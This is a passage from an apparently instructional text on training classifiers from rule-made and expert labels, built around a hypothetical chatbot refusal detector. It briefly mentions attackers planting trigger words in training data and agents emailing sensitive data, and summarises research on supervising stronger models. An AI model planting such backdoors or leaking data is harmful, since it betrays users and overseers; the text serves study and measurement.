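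For a refusal detector, the team should find out why experts disagree before combining their labels. If one expert missed something in the reply, a discussion will settle it. If they apply different standards, whoever owns the definition of refusal has to choose one, and the experts should then re-read the affected replies. If a reply is still contested, the team can keep the split as a soft label, such as 0.67 when two out of three experts call it a refusal, or leave the reply out of training. A majority vote would hide the disagreement and train the model to make overconfident predictions on contested replies.

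### What to do with the corrections

The simplest use of a correction is to replace the silver label. Correcting 200 of the 950 errors lowers the batch's error rate from 9.5% to 7.5%. That is a small improvement for a day's work, and it doesn't improve the labels on next month's replies.

Changing the rule that caused an error helps with every later batch. Suppose 60 of the 200 corrected replies are refusals followed by a list of alternatives, and Rule C labelled them "not a refusal". Making Rule C abstain whenever the first sentence contains "unfortunately" might avoid most of these errors, but it might also lose some correct votes. The team should therefore test the new version on replies that weren't used to design the change.

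To change rules, the team needs the expert's reasons as well as the labels. He et al. compared ways of collecting those reasons. The tutoring project's two experts had met weekly for six months to revise their codebook, which defines each label. He et al. had a language model revise the earliest version, using expert feedback on the cases where the six models disagreed most. In one version of the experiment, the experts answered general questions about the definitions without seeing the cases. In another, they labelled the cases and explained each label.

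Language models then labelled a test set with each codebook. Accuracy was 57.8% with the codebook from the six months of meetings, 60.5% with the best version based on questions, and 64.9% with the one based on labels and reasons. Two automatic methods that revised the codebook without experts did worse than leaving it as it was.

This suggests that experts express their knowledge better when they judge real cases than when they answer questions in the abstract. But the few hours of feedback came from experts who already knew the task, so that figure excludes the time they spent learning it. The test also measured how well language models could follow each codebook, and a codebook that two colleagues wrote for their own use may leave out what they had settled in conversation. Even with the best codebook, the models mislabeled about a third of the utterances.

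The corrections can also serve as gold labels for fine-tuning, after the model has trained on the silver ones.

### Expert labels after silver ones: CheXbert

*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested this sequence on written reports of chest X-rays. The task was to identify which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, a fracture or a medical device, each report mentioned, and whether it described them as present, absent or uncertain. An existing rule-based program, CheXpert, already did this by searching for words on a list and then applying grammatical patterns to detect negation and doubt.

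They trained BERT, a small language model, on CheXpert's labels for 190,460 reports. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled and discussed until they agreed, with a quarter of these set aside for choosing when to stop. The test set was 687 reports from another institution. The scores are F1, averaged over the 14 findings:

| Source of the labels | F1 | 95% interval |
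|---|---|---|
| CheXpert's rules | 0.743 | 0.719 to 0.764 |
| Model trained on expert labels only | 0.705 | 0.680 to 0.725 |
| Model trained on rule labels only | 0.755 | 0.731 to 0.774 |
| Model trained on rule labels, then expert labels | 0.775 | 0.753 to 0.795 |
| Expert labels only, with two additions | 0.770 | 0.747 to 0.790 |
| Rule labels, then expert labels, with two additions (CheXbert) | 0.798 | 0.775 to 0.816 |
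| A radiologist | 0.805 | 0.784 to 0.823 |

The two additions were a version of BERT pre-trained on medical text, and back-translation, in which software translates each expert-labelled report into German and back to get a second wording with the same labels. A physician checked 100 reworded reports and found that 14 had lost or changed a major part of their meaning. Back-translation still raised the score of the model trained on both kinds of label from 0.775 to 0.795, which was almost all of the additional gain.

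The rule labels added 0.070 to the plain model's score but only 0.028 once the additions were in place. With those additions, the roughly 750 expert labels used for training were enough to beat the rules. This fits the evidence on the crossover point, since better pre-training makes each gold label more useful. The radiologist's score measures how well one radiologist's labels matched another's. CheXbert came within 0.007 of that score, but the score doesn't measure how often either radiologist was right.

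The model trained only on rule labels learned some wordings that the rules could not handle:

- It marked a consolidation (a patch of lung filled with fluid or other material) as uncertain when a report said it "cannot be entirely excluded". The rules marked it as present.
- It understood that "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" denies the fracture. The rules marked the fracture as present.
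- It recognised an enlarged heart despite the misspelling "cariomegaly".

It also made mistakes that the rules avoided. It marked "mild cardiomegaly" as uncertain, as well as "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema", the latter probably because of the "and/or". It got only eight more of the 9,618 test set labels right than the rules did. It was better on denials and uncertain mentions but worse on findings that were present.

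CheXbert got 131 more labels right than CheXpert's rules. The rules and the model trained only on their labels both missed "heart is mildly enlarged", because CheXpert's list contained "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" alone. Both also labelled a device as present after "interval removal of PICC lines", and pneumonia as present when it had "completely resolved". CheXbert got all of these right. Training on about a thousand expert-labelled reports therefore corrected errors that the model had learned from 190,460 rule-labelled ones.

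Twelve of the 14 findings improved over the rules, nine of them by a statistically significant margin. The largest gain was 0.151, for pneumonia. Lung lesion fell by 0.019 and lung opacity by 0.021, though both falls could be due to chance. Rarity can't explain both, because the rules had marked lung opacity as present in about half of the training reports and lung lesions in under 4%. A team using the same sequence should therefore check each class separately and consider keeping the rule where fine-tuning hasn't helped.

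### Corrections that contradict the silver label

Zhu and colleagues tested which gold labels help most in this last step. They trained a model on silver labels, then fine-tuned it on sets of gold examples with different agreement ratios, the share of examples whose gold label matches the silver one. Performance was best at a ratio of around 50% and fell substantially above 70%. Even a ratio of zero, where every gold label contradicted the silver one, gave decent results on most datasets, though not on the one for question types.

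They explain that a gold label that matches the silver one gives the model no new information and may reinforce a bias it has already learned from the rules, while a gold label that contradicts the silver one shows the model where the rules are wrong.

This gives the hypothetical team another reason to review conflicts. The expert changes 200 of the 500 conflicting replies and confirms 300, an agreement ratio of 60%. The expert changes 48 of 500 random replies, a ratio of about 90%, which is well into the range where Zhu and colleagues saw performance drop.

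Zhu and colleagues compared sets of the same size, so their result doesn't show that the team should throw away confirmed labels to lower the ratio. Cutting the random sample to a ratio of 50% would leave only about 95 of its 500 replies. A set chosen for its contradictions can also distort the class balance. If most of the corrections are missed refusals, fine-tuning on them may teach the model to label too many replies as refusals. The team can try several mixtures and compare them on its validation items. It shouldn't test the finished model on the conflicting replies, because they are much harder than the average reply.

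### Language models as first reviewers

It is cheaper to have a language model do the first review and bring in experts later. In the dataset-finding project of Macalaba and colleagues, GPT-4o reviewed the phrases that a small model had proposed, and people labelled only the test set. The small model proposed every phrase that scored at least 0.15, a threshold set low to give GPT-4o plenty of candidates. GPT-4o could reject "Annual Mindanao Displacement Dashboard" because a dashboard presents data and is not itself a dataset, but it could not add a dataset that the small model had missed.

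In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) labelled 2,947 steps taken by AI agents according to how risky the agent's situation had become. Rules based on the tool and the files involved labelled 85% of the steps, and a language model, Claude Haiku, labelled the ambiguous 15%. The two researchers then checked a sample from every type of task.

The rule-made labels were judged "mechanically correct", meaning that the rules had done what their authors intended. But the rules only check whether an agent sent an e-mail after reading sensitive data, not whether it removed the sensitive parts first. The language model never reviewed those cases because the rules had not abstained on them. If a language model only receives cases the rules can't label, any cases the rules label wrongly go straight into the training data.

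Having the language model review everything avoids that gap, but its mistakes aren't random. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared many combinations of model and prompt with manual labels, and found that the language models agreed more with each other than with people. Choosing the combination with the best F1 did not reliably reduce the bias. A second language model is therefore a weaker check on the first than a second person would be. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends testing, for every new task, whether a language model does better than trained non-experts, especially when the task is subjective or highly specialised.

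Suppose a language model relabels the hypothetical team's whole batch and disagrees with the rules on 900 replies. Experts review those and find 650 errors in the silver labels, a much better yield than the rule conflicts gave. The other 300 errors are on replies where the rules and the language model make the same mistake, perhaps because a polite change of subject reads like an answer. An expert would find about seven of these in a random sample of 200 from the remaining 9,100 replies, and without that sample the team would have no sign of them.

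The team also loses what its experts would have learned from reading the replies. A language model can identify ambiguous definitions, and He and colleagues used one to write questions for the experts about them. But when the model proposed its own revisions, it could not determine which side of a boundary the experts would choose.

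## How the rules bias the trained model

A model trained on rule-made labels tends to follow the rules even where they don't match the concept the team intends. The hypothetical team's first three rules illustrate all three causes of this rule bias. Rules A and B look for "I can't" or "I cannot" and return "refusal". Rule C looks for three or more numbered lines and returns "not a refusal".

The model can learn the words that trigger a rule instead of the concept. After a majority vote, with ties left out, 133 of the 250 replies in the development sample have a label, 73 "refusal" and 60 "not a refusal". Every reply labeled "refusal" contains "I can't" or "I cannot", and no reply labeled "not a refusal" does. A model that checks only for those words therefore fits the training labels perfectly, and better than a model that had learned the real concept, because about a fifth of the replies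 labeled "refusal" aren't refusals.

The training data also contains only the kinds of reply that the rules label. Every "not a refusal" example is a numbered list, whereas most real answers are ordinary prose. Treating every reply without a numbered list as a refusal would match 130 of the 133 labels. A model that learned to do this would call "Yes, Paris is the capital of France" a refusal.

The rules also encode one interpretation of refusal, in which the reply must contain a statement that the model won't help. Rule C labels a numbered recipe without the quantities "not a refusal". An expert who both wrote the rules and reviews the labels will probably accept that label. A gold test set can reveal the other two problems, but not this one if the same expert labels the test set.

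### Random errors and rule-made errors

Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, measured the damage done by trigger words. They labelled news articles, newsgroup posts and film reviews using a short list of these words for each class. On newsgroup posts in five categories, 12.5% of the labels were wrong. A classifier trained on all the labels scored 80.1%, while one trained on only the correct labels scored 90.6%.

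A common way to find correctly labeled texts is to train a classifier on all the labels and keep the texts whose labels it considers most probable. This worked badly on the word-list labels because many of the labels the classifier was most confident about were wrong.

Dong and colleagues then made a second set of labels for the same texts by flipping true labels at random, matching the first set's error rates overall, within each class and between each pair of classes. With these labels the method worked, and the classifier's confidence was a good guide to which labels were right.

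When a rule mislabels a text, the text always contains the words that triggered the rule, so the classifier can learn to connect those words with the wrong label. For example, a post about pointless car options was labeled "computer" because it mentioned power windows, and one about an abortion protest was labeled "science" because it mentioned a circuit judge. Once the classifier has learned to associate "windows" with computers, it confidently mislabels the car post too. It stays unsure about a randomly flipped label because nothing in the text predicts the error. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they plant a trigger word in training data together with a label of their choice.

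### Deleting the trigger

The simplest remedy is to delete the trigger words from each training text but keep the label, so that the classifier has to learn from the rest of the text. Dong and colleagues used a classifier trained this way to pick the more reliable half of the labels, then trained the final model on those. They also tried deleting words at random, for cases where nobody knows the triggers any more. The figures are percentages:

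| Texts | Wrong silver labels | Accuracy, triggers deleted | Accuracy, random words deleted | Accuracy, correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 16.3 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Newsgroups, 5 topics | 12.5 | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, 5 topics | 11.5 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| Newsgroups, 17 topics | 25.7 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, 26 topics | 31.8 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

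The last column is computed using true labels, so it shows the most any selection method could achieve. On the 26 New York Times topics, random deletion scored about 40 points higher than the same method on intact texts.

Random deletion works because a text usually has one or two triggers and many other useful words. Suppose a program deletes each word with probability *p*, and a text has *s* triggers and *c* other words that indicate its class. The text loses all its triggers with probability *p*^*s* and keeps at least one useful word with probability 1 − *p*^*c*. The share of texts for which both happen is

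*r* = *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*^*c*),

which is largest when *p* = (*s* ÷ (*s* + *c*))^(1/*c*).

For one trigger and 27 useful words, the typical count in the AG News texts, the best *p* is (1/28)^(1/27), or about 0.88. The program then deletes 88% of the words and keeps about three of the 27 useful ones. The share *r* of texts that lose the trigger but keep at least one useful word is 0.884 × (1 − 1/28), or about 85%. Another 12% keep the trigger, and 3% lose the trigger and all the useful words. Deleting only half the words would leave the trigger in half the texts, while deleting 95% would remove every useful word from a quarter of them.

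This is a generous count, because it treats every word as useful except punctuation and common words such as "the". If only five of the 27 were useful, deleting 88% would give an *r* of 41%. In the experiments, though, accuracy peaked at deletion rates of around 90% or more, which is roughly the best rate according to the formula.

Random deletion might also help just by making the training texts harder to memorise. To test this, Dong and colleagues always kept the triggers and deleted other words at random. The results were clearly worse, although each text differed by only a word or two. Deleting the triggers first and then other words at random was only slightly better than plain random deletion. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing the triggers.

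The method did not clearly help when the labels came from a system that compares texts with the classes by meaning, without trigger words. It is unlikely to help much with labels from a language model either.

Refusals are also harder to handle by random deletion than news topics. An article about football is still clearly about football without the word "football", but deleting "I can't help with" from "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" leaves almost nothing. With one trigger and three other useful words, the best deletion rate is 63% and *r* is only 47%. Rewording would suit the hypothetical team better. They could have a language model rewrite each reply without the stock phrases and keep the original label. In the topic experiments, rewriting each text with a paraphrasing model did at least as well as random deletion, though the paraphrasing settings were tuned more carefully.

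### Replies that no rule labels

Deleting triggers doesn't give the model any examples of the replies the rules skip. The word lists that Dong and colleagues used covered 72% of the New York Times articles but only 9% of the film reviews. They trained a model on the labelled texts, used it to label the rest, added its most confident labels to the training data, and repeated this five times. This broadens the training data but can add the model's mistakes to it.

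Another way is to apply a label to more than the passage that triggered it. Tannier, Paris and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hybrid Approaches for our Participation to the n2c2 Challenge on Cohort Selection*, which used hospital notes to decide which patients qualified for a clinical trial. For alcohol abuse they wrote 20 rules for positive cases, such as "drinks heavily", and 40 for negative ones, such as "etoh: social" ("etoh" means alcohol). The rules were precise but missed most cases, yet they still found 1,500 positive and 13,000 negative patients in about two million unlabelled notes. Each label applied to all of the patient's notes, and Tannier and colleagues expected many of those notes to describe the same drinking in other words.

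The whole system came third among 45 teams, but this method handled only three of the 13 conditions, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the method works. The method also needs rules for both classes, so the team could not use it for six other conditions, because notes almost never record, for example, that a patient has not taken a dietary supplement.

The hypothetical team could apply the same idea by labelling whole conversations. When the rules mark one reply as a refusal and the user asks again, the next reply is often a refusal in different words.

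Without examples like these, the model has to extrapolate to replies unlike those it has seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a strong model trained on weaker models' labels often did worse than those models when the test items differed in kind from the training items. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), confidently wrong labels do the most harm in such cases, and a rule that always returns a firm label produces many of them.

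### The reading behind the words

Small changes in the words a team chooses can change the model's accuracy a lot. Jin, Bhatia and Wanvarie (2021), in *Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation*, trained the same kind of classifier from different word lists to separate international business news from economic news. Using only the word "economy" for the second class gave 70.7% accuracy. A list of 16 related words gave 79.3%, five words picked from that list gave 81.7%, and a list compiled by earlier researchers gave 91.5%.

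However, expert lists are not always better. On business versus sports, the two category names scored 93.0%, while an expert list that included "hockey", "tennis" and "basketball" for sports scored 79.4%. The expert list may have scored lower because it covered only three sports.

Jin and colleagues chose their words without gold labels, by checking how much classifiers built from different words agreed. This can reveal a bad word among good ones, but not an assumption behind all the words, such as that refusals are always explicit. Only someone who didn't write the rules is likely to notice such an assumption.

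### When a model does better than its rules

A model can outperform the rules that labelled its training data, but this depends heavily on how much pre-training it had. In the RoBERTa experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the versions pre-trained on only 1 or 10 million words soon copied the rules, while the fully pre-trained version at first outperformed them.

Early in training, the full version agreed more with the gold labels than with the rule-made labels, although it had seen only the rule-made ones. With further training, its predictions moved back towards the rules. The smallest version also has fewer parameters, but the 10-million-word version has the same design as the full one, so the difference between those two comes from pre-training. Stopping training at the right moment keeps the closer match to the gold labels, but a team needs gold labels to identify that moment.

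Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a similar test on much larger models. To study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, they used weak models in place of the people. They trained a small model on gold labels, had it label new items, and trained a large model on those labels. They then measured how far the large model's performance had moved from the small model's toward that of a large model trained on gold labels.

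In one image test, the weak model scored 56.6%, the strong model trained on its labels scored 64.2%, and the strong model trained on true labels scored 74.9%. Training on the weak model's labels closed 42% of the gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on true labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

With language models from the GPT-4 family, the results depended on the task. On 22 text classification tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were closer in size. For predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the share was usually about 10%.

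Burns and colleagues also found that models came to copy their supervisors' mistakes during training. When the strong model was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the text tasks, stopping at the best point, chosen with gold labels, closed 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. A training term that rewards the strong model for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels, also reduced the copying. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, it raised the typical share of the performance gap closed on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

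In the experiment most relevant to rules, Burns and colleagues compared kinds of label error. They built weak supervisors that used only some of the features available to the strong model, so the strong model could reproduce all of their mistakes. It performed barely better than these supervisors. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the strong model did much better than the labels. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the strong model could reproduce, the strong model performed about as well as the original supervisor, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

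A model can easily reproduce a keyword rule's errors when it reads the same text as the rule. That is probably why the chest X-ray model in the previous section repeated many of its rules' mistakes until it was trained on expert labels. The astronomy network of Crossland and colleagues avoided this because it read only abstracts, which its rules ignored.

Recent theory describes the same pattern. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that earlier work attributes to the strong model: it can represent more, it has stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or it stops training early. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student copies the teacher's errors one for one in the patterns it learns and filters out much of the teacher's other errors.

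*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) applies this to a team with several sources of labels. In its basic case, the student's error is the error it would have with perfect labels plus the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent. In one example, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. A less accurate rule whose mistakes the model cannot reproduce can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one.

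Li and Cai also construct two situations that share the same unlabelled data and the same supervisors' labels. In one, a model trained on the first supervisor's labels improves on them, and in the other it does worse than them. Without some gold labels, a team cannot tell which situation it is in. The proofs cover linear learners, not fine-tuning of whole language models, so they explain the experiments but don't predict the results for a particular model.

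More silver labels won't solve the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified regression setting, training briefly on weak labels does not generally lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

### Unequal errors across groups

A rule can also work well for one group of people and badly for another. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that labels loan applications by a credit score threshold. The rule may be accurate in general but poor for recent immigrants, who have had less time to build a credit history. In the paper's mathematical model, a rule's accuracy for a group falls towards that of a coin toss as the group's data get further from the cases the rule suits.

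They tested this on online comments, using seven word lists to mark comments as toxic. The lists included swear words and threats, but also "black", "african", "muslim", "gay" and "woman". They compared comments that mention Black people with all the others. In this table, the flagging gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of comments the model marks as toxic. The recall gap is the same difference among the comments that really are toxic. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

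| Labels used for training | Accuracy | F1 | Flagging gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 89.3 | 25.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Word lists | 85.4 | 22.3 | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| Word lists after correction | 88.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

The word lists lowered accuracy by only four points but made the flagging gap, which accuracy does not measure, almost seven times as large.

The correction estimates how accurate each rule is for each group. If a rule is much less accurate for one group, the correction gives each item in that group the rule's vote on the most similar item in the other group. Both gaps nearly disappeared, but mostly because the model stopped flagging comments (its F1 was 4.7%). About a tenth of the comments are toxic, so a model that flagged none would be about 90% accurate and have no gap.

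The correction worked better for predicting which bank customers would open a deposit account. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 87.6%, F1 rose from 25.8% to 55.0%, and the recall gap between customers over and under 25 fell from 45 points to 6. The worst rule had labelled single people as likely customers, and most people under 25 are probably single. On a census dataset, however, one version of the correction widened the recall gap from 33 points to 98.

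Rules don't always widen the gaps between groups. On a set of hate speech from social media, the same word lists were little better than guessing, so Shin and colleagues added five existing toxicity classifiers as rules. The recall gap was then 13 points, against 12 with true labels. However, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) proves that majority vote can amplify group differences when there are few labellers, and that this effect fades quickly as reasonably good labellers are added. The proof is about human labellers, but it may also be relevant to sparse rules, which give most items only one or two votes.

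Human labels can have the same fault. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Sap and colleagues (2019) found models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators labelled a tweet offensive significantly less often when they were told its likely dialect. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), Sap and colleagues also found that classifiers flagged up to 46% of the harmless tweets in this dialect. So gold labels from people who don't know a dialect will not fix a word list that treats it as offensive.

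For the hypothetical team, the most likely problem is language. Suppose some users write in Spanish. Rules A and B match English phrases, so they miss every Spanish refusal, but Rule C counts numbered lines in any language. Every Spanish reply in the training data would then be labelled "not a refusal", and the model could learn to treat Spanish as a sign of an answer. If it did, any comparison of refusal rates between languages would be wrong.

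### Checking for rule bias

The team can look for each of these problems with gold-labelled replies that it has kept out of training and fine-tuning. The most direct check is to split the results by whether a reply contains a trigger. Suppose the team has 300 refusals, in the same proportions as its development sample:

| Invented example | Refusals | Found by the model | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
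| Contains "I can't" or "I cannot" | 232 | 225 | 97% |
| Contains neither | 68 | 20 | 29% |
| All | 300 | 245 | 82% |

The model finds fewer than a third of the refusals that a simple search for the two phrases misses, although its overall recall is 82% and the search would find 77%. The team should make the same split for replies that no rule labels, and check how many ordinary prose answers the model misclassifies as refusals.

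The second check is to change only the trigger. The team can reword "I can't help with that" as "That's not something I'm able to do" and see how many of the 225 refusals the model still finds. Rewording is better than deleting because a reply without its refusal phrase may no longer be a refusal. The team should also test the reverse by adding a quoted "I can't make it on Friday" to ordinary answers. If many predictions change, the model relies on the phrase.

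The team may not know every pattern its model has picked up, such as a reply's length. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for finding such shortcuts and testing whether they drive a classifier's predictions. A language model suggests patterns, which must be ones a program can check directly, such as particular words, counts or length ratios. The team could use the same approach to list candidate patterns, then edit replies to test each one.

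To measure how much the model has copied the rules, the team can count how often the model agrees with the rules on replies where experts overruled them. The team should also train a comparison model on gold labels alone, because a model that has never seen the rules may get some of the same replies wrong just because they are hard. Only agreement with the rules beyond that of the comparison model is a sign of copying.

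Without such a set, agreement with the silver labels gives a rougher estimate of how many of the rules' errors the model repeats. The team's first rules were wrong on 9.5% of replies. If the model matches the rules' labels on 97% of replies, it can have avoided their errors on at most 3%. It must then repeat them on at least 6.5% of replies, more than two thirds of the rules' mistakes.

None of these checks can reveal an interpretation of the concept that the rules and the gold labels share. To find one, someone who has seen neither the rules nor the guideline should label perhaps 100 replies, judging only whether the user got what they asked for. If this person often labels a reply a refusal when the gold label is "not a refusal", the team should review the definition of a refusal before changing the model.

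## How label errors reach later results

The hypothetical team's first rules have no phrase for refusals that thank the user and then change the subject, so these refusals get the silver label "not a refusal". A model trained on these labels learns to treat a polite change of subject as an answer. It then makes the same mistake on new replies, so the refusal rate the team reports each month is too low.

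On the invented test replies in the previous section, the model found 97% of the refusals that contain "I can't" or "I cannot" but only 29% of the others, or 82% overall. If the chatbot refuses 30% of requests, the monthly report shows about 24.5%, ignoring false alarms. Suppose a product manager then rewrites the chatbot's instructions so that it declines more politely, and half of its refusals now contain neither phrase. The chatbot still refuses 30% of requests, but the model finds only 63% of the refusals, so the report shows 19%. The manager wrongly concludes that the new instructions cut refusals by more than a fifth.

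A label error that is obvious in the original reply can't be seen in a monthly percentage. How much damage such errors do, and whether the team can undo it, depends mostly on what the errors have in common.

### Errors that depend only on the class

In the simplest case, the rules miss the same share of every kind of refusal and wrongly flag the same share of every kind of non-refusal. Researchers call this class-dependent noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class.

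Suppose the rules miss 20% of refusals and flag 5% of other replies. If the true probability that a reply is a refusal is *t*, the probability that its silver label is "refusal" is

0.8 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*) = 0.05 + 0.75 × *t*.

A well-trained model learns this silver probability. The team calls a reply a refusal if the model's output is above 0.5, which means *t* must be above 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6. Every reply with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.6 gets the wrong label, so the model misses refusals even if it has learned the silver labels perfectly.

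The team should move the cut-off to 0.425, because a true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a silver probability of 0.05 + 0.375 = 0.425. Nothing else needs fixing, because the silver probability rises steadily with the true one and the model therefore ranks replies correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about a physics task, where a model can learn the best scores directly from noisy labels and the only difficulty is finding the right threshold.

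If the rules make errors at the same rate in both classes, even the classification threshold stays at 0.5. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) simulated this by randomly flipping 30% of the training labels in data where one class made up 90% of the items. The best possible classifier had an error rate of 7%. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines came close to that rate with enough data, but linear discriminant analysis stayed clearly worse however much data it had, so random errors can still harm some kinds of model.

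### Errors that depend on the item

Written rules don't make errors like these. They miss refusals with unusual wording and flag answers that contain quoted phrases, so the chance of an error depends on features of the reply. This is feature-dependent noise. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general formula for getting back to the true probability:

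*t* = (*s* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *f*),

where *s* is the silver probability, *m* is the chance that the rules miss a refusal and *f* is the chance that they flag another reply. With class-dependent noise, *m* and *f* are two numbers that the team can estimate from a gold sample. With feature-dependent noise, each reply has its own *m* and *f*.

Suppose the rules work better on replies about cooking than on replies about medicine:

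| Invented example | Refusals missed | Other replies flagged | Silver cut-off that matches a true 0.5 | True probability when the silver one is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10% | 2% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Medicine | 50% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.75 |

A cooking reply and a medical reply with the same model output of 0.4 should get different labels, so no single cut-off labels both correctly. The ranking is also wrong, because a cooking reply with a true probability of 0.5 scores higher than a medical reply with a true probability of 0.75.

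The team could estimate separate error rates for each topic. Getting 50 refusals from each of 20 topics would take about 3,300 gold labels, more than enough to train a model without any rules. The team would also have to know that the error rates depend on topic rather than length, language or tone.

Some feature-dependent noise doesn't change which classifier is best at a cut-off of 0.5. Menon and colleagues prove this for noise where a reply's chance of a wrong label is always below one half and doesn't depend on its true class. This covers replies that are simply hard to judge. The result doesn't extend to other cut-offs. If the team wants to flag every reply with a true probability above 0.3, the matching cut-off on the silver-label probability is 0.34 where 10% of labels are wrong and 0.42 where 30% are.

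The formula works worst for a written rule, which always gives the same text the same label. Among replies that contain the trigger, the rule flags every reply, whether or not it is a refusal, so *m* is 0 and *f* is 1. The denominator is then zero, and the silver label carries no information about the true class beyond the presence of the trigger. The same is true of replies without the trigger if the team labels them all "not a refusal". A model that reads the same text as the rules and fits their labels perfectly has therefore learned only the rules, and a better cut-off can't improve it.

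### Models trained on a language model's labels

Labels from a language model don't follow a fixed list of triggers, but their errors aren't random either. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa, the small model used in several earlier comparisons, on gold labels and on labels from two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each classifier five times and counted the share of test items that got the same prediction every time. All figures are percentages:

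| Task | Accuracy: gold labels | Accuracy: 3B labels | Accuracy: 7B labels | Same prediction in all runs: gold | Same: 3B | Same: 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 86.6 |
| Product categories | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 88.5 | 47.4 | 77.5 |

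Accuracy barely changed on film reviews but fell on all the harder tasks, mostly because the language model and the classifier both did badly on the rarer classes.

The instability matters more for later results, because the accuracy of a single run doesn't show it. On the manifestos, with labels from the larger model, fewer than a third of the texts got the same label in all five runs. On the tweets, the accuracy of those five runs had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared to 0.2 with gold labels. A team that retrains its refusal model every month could easily mistake this instability for a change in the chatbot. Before comparing two months, it should classify the same old replies with both months' models.

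Lu and Smith also show that adding silver labels soon stops improving accuracy. This is because more silver labels can't remove the language model's systematic mistakes, which the formula for the crossover point represents as the fixed error δ.

One repair replaced the labels in which the language model had the lowest confidence with gold ones, which helped little and made the tweet results worse. A second repair prompted the model five times for each label, with different worked examples, and used a human label wherever the answers differed. This raised accuracy to 95.1% on product categories, 81.6% on manifestos and 89.2% on tweets, but some of the gain must come from having more human labels, and prompting five times costs five times as much.

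Stronger labellers have given better results. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) found that several classifiers trained on labels from a GPT model performed about as well as classifiers trained on human labels. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters was a small model even in early 2025, so the accuracy losses in the table are probably larger than a team would see today. The advice to train more than once is easy to follow and applies to any labeller.

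### When the real data have a different class balance

Teams often train on a balanced set, with equal numbers of each class, and then use the model on data where one class is rare. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, did this with silver labels that language models had assigned to songs. They trained a classifier for each of four themes on 800 lyrics, half with the theme and half without, and tested it on 1,572 lyrics with human-validated labels and a natural balance of themes. The last column below follows from the other three:

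| Theme | Lyrics with the theme | Precision | Recall | Lyrics the classifier flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-esteem | 32% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| High self-control | 42% | 45% | 93% | 86% |
| Seeking belonging | 63% | 68% | 97% | 90% |
| Seeking recognition | 14% | 21% | 89% | 60% |

Someone who used the last classifier to study pop music would report that 60% of songs are about seeking recognition, compared with 14% in the human labels.

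Smith and colleagues say that moving to naturally imbalanced data can amplify the biases in the silver labels. The balanced training set probably explains more of the low precision than the labels do. On a balanced test set, the recognition classifier classified 68.5% of lyrics correctly. If it was equally accurate on both classes, moving to data with 14% positives would by itself lower its precision to about 26%. The measured precision was 21%. But the classifier also flagged about 55% of the lyrics without the theme, compared with the 32% or so expected from its accuracy on the balanced set, and the theme's rarity alone can't explain that difference. The human and silver labels may be based on different definitions of seeking recognition, or the test lyrics may be of a different kind.

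The hypothetical team faces the greatest risk if it trains on equal numbers of refusals and answers and then uses the model on a chatbot that rarely refuses. It can avoid most of this risk by training on refusals and answers in their natural proportions, or by choosing the cut-off on a random gold sample of the replies it wants to classify.

### A false comparison between two chatbots

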